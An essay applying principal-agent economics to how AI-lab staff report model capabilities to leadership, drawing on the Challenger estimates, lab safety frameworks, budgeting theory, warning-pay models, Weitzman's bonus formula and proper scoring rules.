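# Incentives for truthful reporting of model capabilities inside AI labs

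## What technical staff know that leadership does not

Executives at a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable models of its day, decide how much money each new model gets, what safeguards it needs and whether anyone outside may use it. Most of what they know about the model comes from capability reports by the engineers who trained it and the evaluators who tested it. A capability report here is any statement that staff pass upward about what a model can do, from a formal evaluation document to a message to a manager. The large labs have written rules tied to these reports. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. Each lab names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt, so a single honest report can cost the lab a lot of money.

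Economists and accountants have studied for decades why staff would tell leadership what they know, mostly in factories and divisional budgeting. No published formal model seems to cover an AI lab, so applying their results to one requires inference.

### The shuttle estimates

The best-known example of this gap comes from the space shuttle program. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger. He wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from "roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000". Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

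The engineers disagreed among themselves about how likely the main engines alone were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne put the chance at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. NASA management, to whom the engineers reported, claimed 1 in 100,000. A manager who asked the engineers would have heard estimates that differed more than a hundredfold, with the lowest coming from the company that built the engines. But every engineer's estimate was at least ten times as high as management's.

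Feynman offered two explanations for management's number. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the funds coming, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would point to an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. A better reporting system might have fixed the second problem by getting the engineers' knowledge to managers. But if managers were shading the number to protect their funding, more candor from engineers would have changed little.

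### One finding on its way up

When a model in training completes a piece of research engineering that its predecessor could not, the people watching the training run see it first, in scores on checkpoints that nobody else has used. They choose which results to circulate and leave out a good deal, including which runs failed, how much tuning a score took, and whether anyone expected it. Outsiders seldom see this information. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, about 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

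Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, but the report does not automatically cover unreleased models. It covers an unreleased model once Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, well beyond those of models in earlier reports. That determination also sets a 30-day deadline for a separate analysis. The report also covers any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Without such use, executives get no report on a new model until someone close to the work judges that it is different enough to qualify.

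Colleagues who have started using the model know a lot about it, but their knowledge is mostly what economists call soft information, which nobody else can check, rather than hard information, which others can. METR drew on informal Slack polls and interviews at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had claimed a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. From benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

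An executive who hears "12 times" may come away with a different idea of the lab than one who hears "1.9 times", though both figures could be right, since the first concerns a person's output and the second the pace of the whole enterprise. This distinction affects one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) explained in an April update that readers could take the wording of version 3.0 to mean either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The company settled on capabilities. If the threshold had meant productivity, employees who believed their own poll answers would have had to place Anthropic far past it.

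How well formal evaluation turns impressions into numbers depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A low score can mean a weak model or weak elicitation, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques: best-of-N, in which evaluators sample several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they have the model reason in steps. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. The evaluators had recorded the gaps in an internal report, which is how anyone above them could know about them. Evaluation also relies more on judgment as a model nears a threshold. By February 2026 Anthropic was saying that confidently ruling out one of its AI research thresholds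 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Technical staff also know what counts as failing a test. US aviation authorities treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA, after finding cracks in the shuttle's engines, came to count only a blade that had fractured completely. Feynman noted that no engine had ever failed by that definition. A manager who read "no failures" would not have learned about the cracks.

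Anthropic's policy assigns internal subject-matter experts to assess the risks, draft the report and ask colleagues to look for flaws in it. The experts also have to condense what they find. In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the executive summary of findings takes up about four pages, while the chapter on misalignment alone runs to more than 65. The drafters have great influence over what goes into those four pages, which may be all that a busy reader sees.

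Even a long report with honest drafters leaves room for dispute. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) recounts that in August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the doubling threshold. METR then read the private version of the report along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company's filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if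 Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. But an expectation is hard to audit. The people best placed to form one are those training the next model, so an executive who wants it has to ask them and then decide how far to believe the answer.

### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI puts a committee between the evaluators and the executives. Its head of preparedness leads the technical work, according to a job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders judges whether the safeguards suffice. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise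 approving deployment, doing more evaluation, or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach, but Axios reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the details may have changed.

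Dissent can get lost when a committee advises leadership on deployment. Its members may argue for hours over whether a test was any good and then recommend deployment with conditions. Unless they choose to describe the argument in their recommendation, leadership will think they agreed.

Anthropic's written procedure has no such group. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, receive the draft report and the internal feedback on it. These two people decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy based on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, receive the decision, the report and the feedback afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that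 a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve response plans. In all three companies, then, the people who ran the tests inform the decision but do not make it.

Anthropic has some ways for information to bypass the management chain. At least 200 employees see the final risk report without redactions, so an evaluator has some chance of noticing that a finding was dropped on the way up. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter.

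### Two temptations

Staff can improve their chances of getting compute or a promotion by overstating what their model can do or will soon be able to do. They also have a reason to understate a dangerous ability, because reporting it accurately may delay their project.

Delays long enough to tempt someone to shade a report do happen. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of earlier transfers, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Amodei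 said that no incident had prompted the decision, and nothing suggests that anyone had shaded a report to avoid it. Still, an engineer on one of those teams can see that a finding of danger might delay a training run and perhaps take them away from a job they liked. There is little evidence on which temptation is stronger in practice.

### The economics of asking someone who knows more

The standard vocabulary is easiest to learn from a simpler example than an AI lab. A homeowner wants her bathroom retiled. The job takes two days if the wall behind the old tiles is sound and four if it has rotted. The tiler can tell which by tapping, but the homeowner can't. He won't work for less than $300 a day.

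The homeowner is the principal, who decides and pays. The tiler is the agent, who works and reports, and who is better informed. There is an information asymmetry between them because he learned something by tapping that is relevant to her decision and that she does not know. Suppose she pays for as many days as he says he needs. If the wall is sound, he can say it is rotten and collect $1,200 for work he would have done for $600. The extra $600 is an informational rent, which is what an agent receives beyond the minimum needed to keep him working, because of what he privately knows. He could also take the rent as slack, meaning resources beyond what the task needs, by spreading two days' work over four easy ones. In a lab, slack would be spare compute, staff or time.

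An arrangement is incentive compatible if telling the truth is the agent's best choice. The homeowner could offer a flat $1,200 whatever the wall is like. The tiler would then gain nothing by lying, and an extra dollar for the truth would make honesty strictly better, but she would still pay the $600 rent when the wall is sound. Or she could refuse to pay for more than two days, which would save her the rent but leave a rotten wall unrepaired.

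The principal could try endless other schemes, with second quotes, penalties or rounds of haggling. Theorists don't have to examine each one, because of the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson and several other economists proved in the 1970s. Suppose the agent responds to any given scheme in whatever way serves him best, even by bluffing. Then there is another scheme in which the principal just asks him what he knows, he does best by answering truthfully, and both get the same outcome as in the original scheme.

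To prove this, let θ be what the agent knows. Under the original scheme, he sends a message m(θ), which leads to an outcome g(m(θ)). In a direct scheme, he reports θ and the principal delivers f(θ) = g(m(θ)), in effect choosing the agent's original message for him. He can't gain by claiming θ′ when the truth is θ, because that would give him the same outcome as sending m(θ′) in the original scheme, where m(θ) was already his best message. If a tiler always haggles his way to the price of a rotten wall, this construction yields the flat $1,200.

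So the theorist can consider only truthful schemes and look for the cheapest. The homeowner still pays for honesty, because she now openly hands over as rent what she used to lose to bluffing.

The principle also depends on commitment, a promise about future conduct that the promiser cannot profitably break. Once the tiler has admitted that the wall is sound, the homeowner would like to pay him $600 after all. If the tiler expects this, he says "rotten", and the truthful scheme fails. Leadership at a lab would likewise have to commit, before it hears the news, to what it will do with a report that a model has crossed a threshold and how it will treat the team that sent it. That is a lot to ask of companies whose rules are still changing. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. The principle also assumes that the agent can put everything he knows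 into his message, which is possible for a tiler with one fact to convey but may not be for an evaluator who merely distrusts a score.

There are four competing views of what to do about this. The first takes the tiler at face value and holds that staff will not give up valuable knowledge for nothing, so leadership must reward the truth with money or slack. The second is that the money should go to checking, so that less depends on anyone's word. NASA did this with the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and Feynman rated the checking system "of the highest quality". The third, more hopeful view is that most engineers want to report what they find but fear keeps them quiet, so leadership has to make honesty safe. The fourth starts from Feynman's suspicion about the funding and holds that leadership often knows, or could find out by asking,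 and does not act, so staff need protection from leadership or some of its power to decide.

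## The case that honest reports must be paid for with rents or slack

When a manager who knows more than headquarters asks for a budget, the company has to choose between overpaying and leaving some work undone. In the 1980s, researchers on corporate budgeting concluded that the company should sometimes overpay on purpose and sometimes turn down profitable work.

### Budgets that are too large or too small

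Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, asked how a firm should divide a resource among its divisions when only each division's manager knows how productive the resource would be there. They pointed out that managers in earlier models had no reason to lie, because they didn't care how much they received, so headquarters could simply ask them. To give managers a reason to lie, they assumed that a manager with more resources can reach the same output with less effort, and that headquarters cannot see the effort.

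*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) uses the same gap in knowledge to explain why companies leave their managers some slack and why the return they demand from a project is often higher than the market rate of interest. It also explains rationing, in which companies refuse some worthwhile projects so that teams gain less by overstating their needs.

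Antle and Eppen showed that all three can be part of the best budget a company can set when it knows less than its managers, even though they look like mismanagement. As Baiman, Heinle and Saouma explain in *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, the manager in this model can consume any money the project doesn't need, so he understates how good the project is. The company does best to set one required return, higher than its cost of capital, and give the same budget to every project that meets it. The better projects then have slack, and some projects that would have made money get no funding.

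The same reasoning applies to compute in an AI lab. Suppose a milestone is worth 120 units of compute to the lab. The team knows whether its method needs 60 units or 100, but leadership knows only the chance, p, that 60 will be enough. The team can always find a use for spare compute, so if leadership grants every request, the team will ask for 100 either way.

Leadership could give 100 units to every team that asks. The milestone would always get done, and the lab would gain 20. Leadership could instead cap the amount at 60. The lab would then gain 60 when that was enough and nothing when it wasn't, for an average of 60p. If leadership knew what the team needed, the lab would gain 60 with probability p and 20 otherwise, for an average of 20 + 40p.

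| Chance that 60 units are enough | Lab's gain if leadership knows the need | Gain if it funds every request at 100 | Gain if it funds only at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.33 | 33.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Full funding is better when p is below one third. At p = 0.25 the lab loses 10 on average compared with knowing the truth, all of it slack, because a quarter of the time it hands over 40 units that the team doesn't need. At p = 0.5 the lab also loses 10 on average, because half the time it turns down a milestone that would have gained it 20, though it gives away no slack.

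Leadership can't do better by granting requests for 100 units only some of the time. Suppose it grants them with probability q. A team that needs only 60 could ask for 100 and expect 40q units of slack, so leadership has to give it 60 + 40q units to remove the incentive to exaggerate. If p is the probability that the team needs only 60, the lab's average gain is p(60 − 40q) + (1 − p)20q, or 60p + q(20 − 60p). This rises with q when p is below one third, so leadership should then grant every request for 100. It falls with q when p is above one third, so leadership should then grant none.

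This weakens the claim that honest reports require rents or slack. At p = 0.5, leadership pays no rent. It learns the truth because a team that needs 100 units gains nothing by claiming to need 60. In exchange, it accepts losing some milestones. The lab loses something either way, but it can choose between slack and forgone work.

Evidence from real companies fits this theory without proving it. Baiman and his co-authors cite a 1995 survey by the economists Poterba and Summers, who found that individual companies use several required returns, some above their cost of capital and some below it. But companies may ration funding for other reasons. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* explains a fixed budget or a high required return as a way to keep managers from shirking. An outsider who saw a lab turn down good proposals couldn't tell whether its leaders were worried about exaggeration or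 shirking.

Research projects also tend to get their money in stages, which changes the best budget. Baiman and colleagues studied a manager who takes his slack as equipment, offices or staff. Auditors find it hard to object to such purchases because research needs them, but the manager enjoys them only while the project lasts, so headquarters can take the benefit away by ending it. Baiman and colleagues found that the company should ration funding at the research stage. Later, depending on what the manager claimed at the start, it should continue some projects that will lose money from then on and drop others that would have made money.

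### The price of a warning

After a run of failed films, Samuel Goldwyn told his staff to say exactly what was wrong with him and MGM, "even if it means losing your job". An employee who believed that criticism could get them fired would have said nothing.

Suppose an engineer finds a hazard in a model shortly before its launch. If she stays quiet, she keeps a $100,000 bonus but runs a 20% chance that someone will discover she knew, which would cost her $200,000. Silence is therefore worth $100,000 − 0.2 × $200,000, or $60,000, to her on average. If reporting the hazard means losing the bonus, the lab has to pay her at least $60,000 to report it.

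The lab shouldn't pay more than $100,000 for a hazard report. An engineer who has found nothing gets $100,000 by saying nothing, so above that figure she would earn more by inventing a hazard. Within the range, the lower end is better if engineers can do something to prevent hazards, because at $60,000 an engineer is still $40,000 better off if the model has no hazard, while at $100,000 she has no financial reason to prevent one.

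The lab could also make silence less attractive. If it raised the chance of discovery to 0.5, silence would be worth nothing on average and the lab would not need to pay for the warning. Cutting the launch bonus to $40,000 would have the same effect, but the lab presumably offered $100,000 to get people to work hard on the launch.

### When leadership acts on the warning

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) studied how a company can get both hard work and early warnings from the same person. In their model, an agent first chooses how hard to work, which the principal can't see. He then learns x, the probability that the project will succeed, which is more likely to be high if he worked hard. He reports x to the principal, who may cancel the project. If she lets it run, she gains G if it succeeds and loses B if it fails. She must always pay the agent at least some minimum wage.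 Both care only about their average payoffs.

Suppose first that the principal never cancels. She should then pay the agent a bonus for success and ignore his report when setting his pay. He gains nothing by lying about x, so she learns it without paying extra. If his report let him choose among several pay plans, he would pick the one that best suited his private knowledge. This would raise his average pay and weaken his incentive to work hard.

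She can still use what he tells her. If success looks unlikely, she might license a rival technology while letting the project finish. Levitt and Snyder call this response noninterventionist because the project's outcome can still be observed.

When the principal cancels a project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so she loses her only evidence of how hard the agent worked. She must also pay him something for warning her of trouble, or he'll claim that all is well and hope the project succeeds. Levitt and Snyder found that she should pay him less for a warning than for a success, but more than for a failure he didn't predict.

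A made-up example shows what this costs. A lab gains $3 million if a project succeeds and loses $3 million if it fails, so a project with less than an even chance of success loses money on average. If the team works carelessly, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the team works carefully, the chance is the higher of two numbers drawn at random from that range. Careful work costs the team $60,000 in effort, and the minimum wage is zero.

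If leadership never cancels, careful work raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds. Being careful therefore earns the team an extra sixth of the success bonus on average, so the bonus must be $360,000 to cover its effort. With a two-thirds chance of success, the lab pays the team $240,000 on average. The project earns an average of $1 million before pay, which leaves the lab $760,000.

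Now suppose leadership cancels whenever the chance of success is below one half. A team right at that cutoff could expect half of the success bonus by keeping quiet, so the lab has to pay that much for a warning. Because a careless team would collect this payment half the time and a careful team only a quarter of the time, careful work now raises the team's expected pay by only a twelfth of the success bonus. To motivate careful work, the lab has to double the bonus to $720,000, which raises the payment for a warning to $360,000. The team's average pay rises to $510,000, and the lab is left with $740,000, less than it would have earned by ignoring the warnings.

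| Leadership's rule | Bonus for success | Pay for a warning | Lab's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | $360,000 | none | $760,000 |
| Cancel below one half | $720,000 | $360,000 | $740,000 |
| Cancel below one third | $486,000 | $162,000 | $855,000 |
| Cancel below one half, with no bonuses and careless work | none | none | $750,000 |

The lab does best with a cutoff near one third, which means continuing projects whose chance of success is between one third and one half, although each loses money on average. Cancelling a project just below the break-even point saves very little, but the prospect of cancellation noticeably weakens the team's reason to work carefully. Levitt and Snyder proved in general that a principal who wants high effort should continue some losing projects.

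The lab has to promise this in advance, because once leadership hears that a project has a 45% chance of success, it will want to cancel. A team that expects the cancellation will behave as if the cutoff were one half, and with these numbers leadership would do better not to ask for warnings.

The lab could instead leave the decision to the team, but it would then give up the right to overrule them. If success pays $486,000 and stopping early pays $162,000, the team will stop whenever the chance of success is below one third. Levitt and Snyder pointed out that this works even when x is soft information, such as an engineer's vague impression that a project is going badly, because the contract doesn't have to mention that impression.

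A report that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold is meant to make leadership intervene. If the lab then keeps the model in-house, it may never learn whether the model would have caused harm outside the lab. So threshold reports look like the case in which the lab must offer rents or slack to get honest reports.

But in Levitt and Snyder's model, the cost arises mainly because bad news is a sign of poor work. A dangerous ability may come from excellent work, which leadership can see in the AI model's other test scores. If so, a lab could reward the team for that work and also hold the AI model back, without losing much evidence about the team's effort. Levitt and Snyder's model fits better when the team is reporting its own failure, such as a safeguard that doesn't work. Levitt and Snyder said that a lack of systematic data prevented direct tests of their predictions, so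 their support from real companies is mostly anecdotal.

### Looking for bad news and hiding good news

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the agent learns bad news without searching for it, but an evaluator often has to search and may have other work to do. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies an agent who divides his time between looking for proof that a project is good and looking for proof that it is bad. He earns a wage while he searches. The principal can promise a reward for each kind of proof but can't promise when she will end the project.

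Kuvalekar and Ravi found that the principal should either pay nothing for bad news or pay as much for it as for good news. Levitt and Snyder recommend an amount in between, but in Kuvalekar and Ravi's model the agent cannot change the quality of the project, so a generous reward for bad news doesn't tempt him to do poor work. They also ignore the risk that he might fabricate bad news. In the hazard example, equal pay would be $100,000, and paying any more than that for bad news would make false alarms profitable.

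They also found that rewarding bad news can make sense when the principal is confident in the project but not when she is doubtful, because a confident principal expects to pay the reward only rarely. By the same reasoning, a lab that firmly believed its new model was harmless could promise a large reward for evidence that it was dangerous, at little expected cost.

Without such a reward, the agent spends nearly all his time looking for good news. When the principal becomes pessimistic enough that she is close to firing him, he also starts looking for bad news, but only enough that his failure to find any keeps her from becoming more pessimistic. Something similar could happen in a lab if a team ran only the few danger tests needed to reassure leadership. Leadership would still know very little, even though every report was honest.

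Staff may also hide good news. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, gives the example of a scientist developing a drug who sees a promising result that only he can interpret. If he reports it, his employer can keep him working for a smaller bonus, since success is now more likely. He therefore has a reason to hide the result and keep working for the larger bonus. This resembles the ratchet effect, in which agents hide good performance because revealing it raises their next target.

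Li showed that the employer can't gain by tying pay to such reports, because to get the truth she has to pay the scientist as much as he could earn by hiding it. She can pay him that much without asking for reports, by publishing a schedule of success bonuses in advance. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then fall to a low, constant level, at which only a scientist who has seen something promising will keep working. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which requires yearly progress reports and uses them to decide whether a project continues, but generally sets each year's funding when it first makes the award.

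For AI labs, the result suggests that a team that has found a strong method will keep quiet if it expects leadership to respond by cutting its compute or bonus. Leadership could set both in advance and use the team's reports only to decide what to do next. But that would not protect a team that fears the decision itself, as a team near a capability threshold might.

A team might also report the truth late. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies an agent who privately sees a breakthrough and can prove it whenever he likes. The breakthrough is valuable, but he would be worse off if the principal used it only for her own benefit. Its example is managers who hide how skilled a subordinate has become, for fear that headquarters will move the subordinate elsewhere.

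In an important special case, the best arrangement has a deadline. The agent does well until then even if he has nothing to report, and badly afterwards. The reward for disclosure is just large enough at each moment that he gains nothing by waiting. A lab could imitate this by giving a team generous compute until a certain date and much less afterwards unless it had something to show. The deadline would also hurt teams that had no breakthrough to report, and that harm is part of what the lab would accept in exchange for prompt reports from the others.

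### Slack as a reason to search

Some researchers think slack is useful in itself, not just a cost that leadership tolerates, because people with spare resources try things that a budget committee wouldn't approve. The standard example is 3M's chance discovery of Post-it Notes.

*Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) makes a narrower argument. A manager on a fixed salary has to put in effort to find a good project. If headquarters will learn exactly what the project costs and pay exactly that, he gains nothing from finding a cheap one, so he doesn't try. Headquarters may promise to leave him something, but once he has searched, it will be tempted to take everything back. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Headquarters can protect him by installing an accounting system that gives it less information.

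The milestone example shows this if the team's method can need 60, 80 or 100 units. If the team doesn't search for a better method, it needs 80 or 100 units, with equal chances. If it does search, it needs 60 half the time, and 80 or 100 a quarter of the time each. Suppose leadership checks how many units the work took after it is done, and has to cover that amount.

If leadership sees the exact bill, the team never has any slack, so it doesn't search. The average bill is 90, and the lab gains 30. If leadership sees only whether the bill was below 100, it must pay 80 whenever the bill was below 100, in case the team really used 80. A team that searches then has 20 units left over half the time, for an average of 10. The team will search if this slack is worth more to it than the effort. When it does, the lab's average payment falls to 85 and its gain rises to 35, so the lab earns more when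 leadership has less information about the bill.

This argument concerns effort more than honesty, and it applies only when leadership can't commit itself in advance. Arya and colleagues found that the company would prefer early and detailed information if it could sign a complete contract on the day it hired the manager. They also stressed that extra slack motivates the search. A team that gets the same generous allowance whatever it finds has no more reason to search than a team with no allowance.

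### What a lab could pay with

What would count as rent inside an AI lab has to be inferred. A lab can offer staff compute, time, credit or immunity, as well as money, in return for honest reports. These rewards are not interchangeable, because staff fear losing different things.

Compute is the closest match to Antle and Eppen's slack. A team that overstates its needs can use the excess for experiments that leadership wouldn't have funded. But the team loses a project's compute when the project ends, like the equipment in Baiman and colleagues' model, so a generous allowance gives it one more reason not to say anything that might end the project. Compute would reward people for reporting bad news only if they could keep it for their next project.

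Time works in a similar way. A team that asks for ten weeks and needs six has four weeks for work it prefers. Leadership could also make warnings less painful by extending the deadline when someone reports a hazard, so that the team has time to fix the problem.

If promotions go to people who release models, an engineer whose warning holds a model back loses a chance at promotion as well as a bonus. Leadership could reduce this career loss by crediting the team for the blocked model as finished work. In Levitt and Snyder's terms, this credit would be a wage for a cancelled project. It should be somewhat less than the credit for a successful launch if the team could have avoided the problem.

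Immunity is a promise not to punish people for what they reveal. Suppose the engineer in the hazard example caused the hazard herself and would face the same $200,000 penalty if she admitted it. The lab would have to pay her $260,000 to make the warning worthwhile for her, but only $60,000 if it waived the penalty. Immunity costs the lab no money, but it weakens the incentive to avoid causing hazards. Courts also give up some deterrence when they give a lighter sentence for a guilty plea.

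### When the truth costs nothing

A lab needs to pay staff a rent for honest reports only when they lose something by reporting honestly, concealment is hard to detect, and the lab can't punish concealment severely enough to make up for the low chance of catching it. Even then, the lab can sometimes ration resources instead of paying the rent.

Staff may have no stake in the answer, in which case headquarters can just ask them. Harris and colleagues started from this case. An evaluator would have no stake if her pay, compute and prospects were the same whatever a test showed. Fixed pay alone doesn't remove her stake if she hopes to join the team whose model she is testing.

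The lab can also remove the stake by paying everyone the same whatever they report and whatever happens. Levitt and Snyder noted that the lab then pays nothing extra for honesty, because the agent is indifferent between hiding information and disclosing it. However, flat pay also weakens motivation. In the cancellation example, it gave the lab warnings at no extra charge but careless work, for a profit of $750,000. That was slightly more than the lab earned by paying for careful work and cancelling everything below one half.

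Someone whose bonus depends only on a project's results gains nothing by misreporting its chances, provided that leadership won't cancel the project and the results will be visible. A lab could respond to a worrying report by preparing defences while the launch goes ahead, and it might then get honest reports without giving up rents or slack. For a serious hazard, though, halting the launch may be the only useful response.

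Severe enough penalties for concealment would also remove the rent. With a 0.2 chance of discovery, a penalty of $500,000 would make silence worthless to the engineer. But a lab can't collect more than its staff have, and they can leave. Levitt and Snyder showed that an agent who can quit for his outside wage is in the same position as one the principal can't legally pay less than that wage. AI engineers with offers from rival labs would be especially hard to threaten. Raising the chance of discovery avoids this difficulty, which is the main argument for spending the money on checks.

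If the lab can observe a finding directly and write pay rules around it, staff earn nothing extra for knowing it. In Li's model, once a good result arrives, an employer who can do this pays the scientist only enough to keep him working, though she has to pay more than that beforehand. Li also showed that if the scientist can withhold proof of his finding, the employer does no better than with findings nobody can check, even though he can't fake the proof. So reproducible test results won't remove the rent if the team can decide not to share them.

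Staff can also report bad news without rents or slack when they have no reason to continue a hopeless project. Li identified conditions under which the employer stops the project after bad news and the agent has no incentive to misreport. Presumably, someone who earns only from success has little to gain by working on a project he knows is unlikely to succeed. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a dangerous model that is likely to sell well.

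Finally, staff may want what leadership wants. In Curello and Sinander's model, if a breakthrough creates no conflict of interest, the principal can do as well as if she had seen the breakthrough herself. Levitt and Snyder gave the example of an airline pilot, who doesn't need to be paid to report a fault because he'll be on the plane. They suggested that an airline that doubted its mechanic's warnings could send him along on the flight. AI engineers also live in the world where their lab releases its models, but each would bear only a small part of any harm and might bear a large part of the losses from a delay.

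## Pay formulas that reward accurate capability forecasts

A lab that already plans to measure a model's abilities can ask the team for a forecast first, then base part of the team's pay on how the forecast compares with the result. That way, nobody has to judge whether the team was sincere. The best-known formula of this kind comes from Soviet factories.

### The Soviet bonus formula

Soviet planners set each factory a target and paid a bonus for beating it, so managers understated what they could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and paid more for higher ones. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out how a manager would respond. Leaving aside a base payment, the factory earns b for each unit it forecasts and a for each unit it produces beyond the forecast, and loses c for each unit it falls short. For the scheme to reward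 accurate forecasts, a must be less than b, and b less than c.

Suppose a lab used this formula for a team that knows its model will score 70 on next month's test, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. The team earns the most, 140, by truthfully forecasting 70. A forecast of 60 pays 120 plus 10 for the overshoot, or 130. A forecast of 80 pays 160 minus 30 for the shortfall, also 130.

Usually the team won't know the score exactly. If it raises its forecast by one point and the score turns out higher still, it earns b instead of a for that point, a gain of b − a. If the score turns out lower, it earns b but loses c, a net loss of c − b. The team should keep raising its forecast until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when the chance of the score falling below the forecast is (b − a)/(c − a). With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, that chance is one half, so the team reports its median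 estimate.

With a = 1, b = 1.9 and c = 2, the fraction is 0.9, so the team does best to name a score that it thinks the model has a 10% chance of beating. This 90th percentile suits a hazard estimate because safeguards built for the median would be too weak half the time. Weitzman advised planners to set the rates in proportion to the real costs and benefits of surprises. By that logic, the 90th percentile is the right forecast to ask for when underestimating a hazard by a point does nine times as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount.

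A factory should earn more when it produces more, but a lab wouldn't want to pay a team more for a more dangerous model. To avoid this, the lab can deduct b from the team's pay for every point the model actually scores. With the second set of rates, the team then loses 0.9 for each point the score is above the forecast and 0.1 for each point it is below. The deduction doesn't change the team's best forecast, provided the team can't influence the score.

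Paying a team for accurate forecasts creates a new problem if the team can influence the test result. Weitzman showed that a manager who expects to miss a target will work harder to reach it, as long as the penalty outweighs the extra effort. Planners would welcome that effort, but in a capability test it might go into extra prompting to push a score up to the forecast. And once the lab has stopped rewarding high scores, a team that forecast too low gains by ending its elicitation early. The forecasters therefore shouldn't run the final test.

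Weitzman thought the formula could also get honest cost estimates from government contractors, if costs counted as negative output. A lab could apply it to the compute requests discussed in the previous section. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, a team that needs 60 units and asks for 100 loses 40 units of bonus if it returns the spare compute and 80 if it uses it all. The team would therefore request what it needs unless it valued the spare compute more than the lost bonus.

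Weitzman called the scheme "a clever innovation" but wanted to see how it worked in practice. He had read scattered reports of enterprises struggling to understand it. His analysis set aside the ratchet effect. Economists later studied the wider family of such formulas, for example in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* (Osband and Reichelstein, 1985).

### Scoring a probability

Leadership will often want the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a model crossing a named threshold in a test by an independent group. A scoring rule converts the stated probability and the result into a payment. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating the probability she believes.

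A common proper rule uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the lab pays an evaluator $10,000 × (1 − Brier score), and she believes the model has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold.

| Probability she reports | Pay if the model crosses | Pay if it does not | Average pay, given her belief |
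|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 10% | $1,900 | $9,900 | $7,500 |
| 30% | $5,100 | $9,100 | $7,900 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

The squaring is essential. If the lab deducted the plain gap instead, she would do best to report zero.

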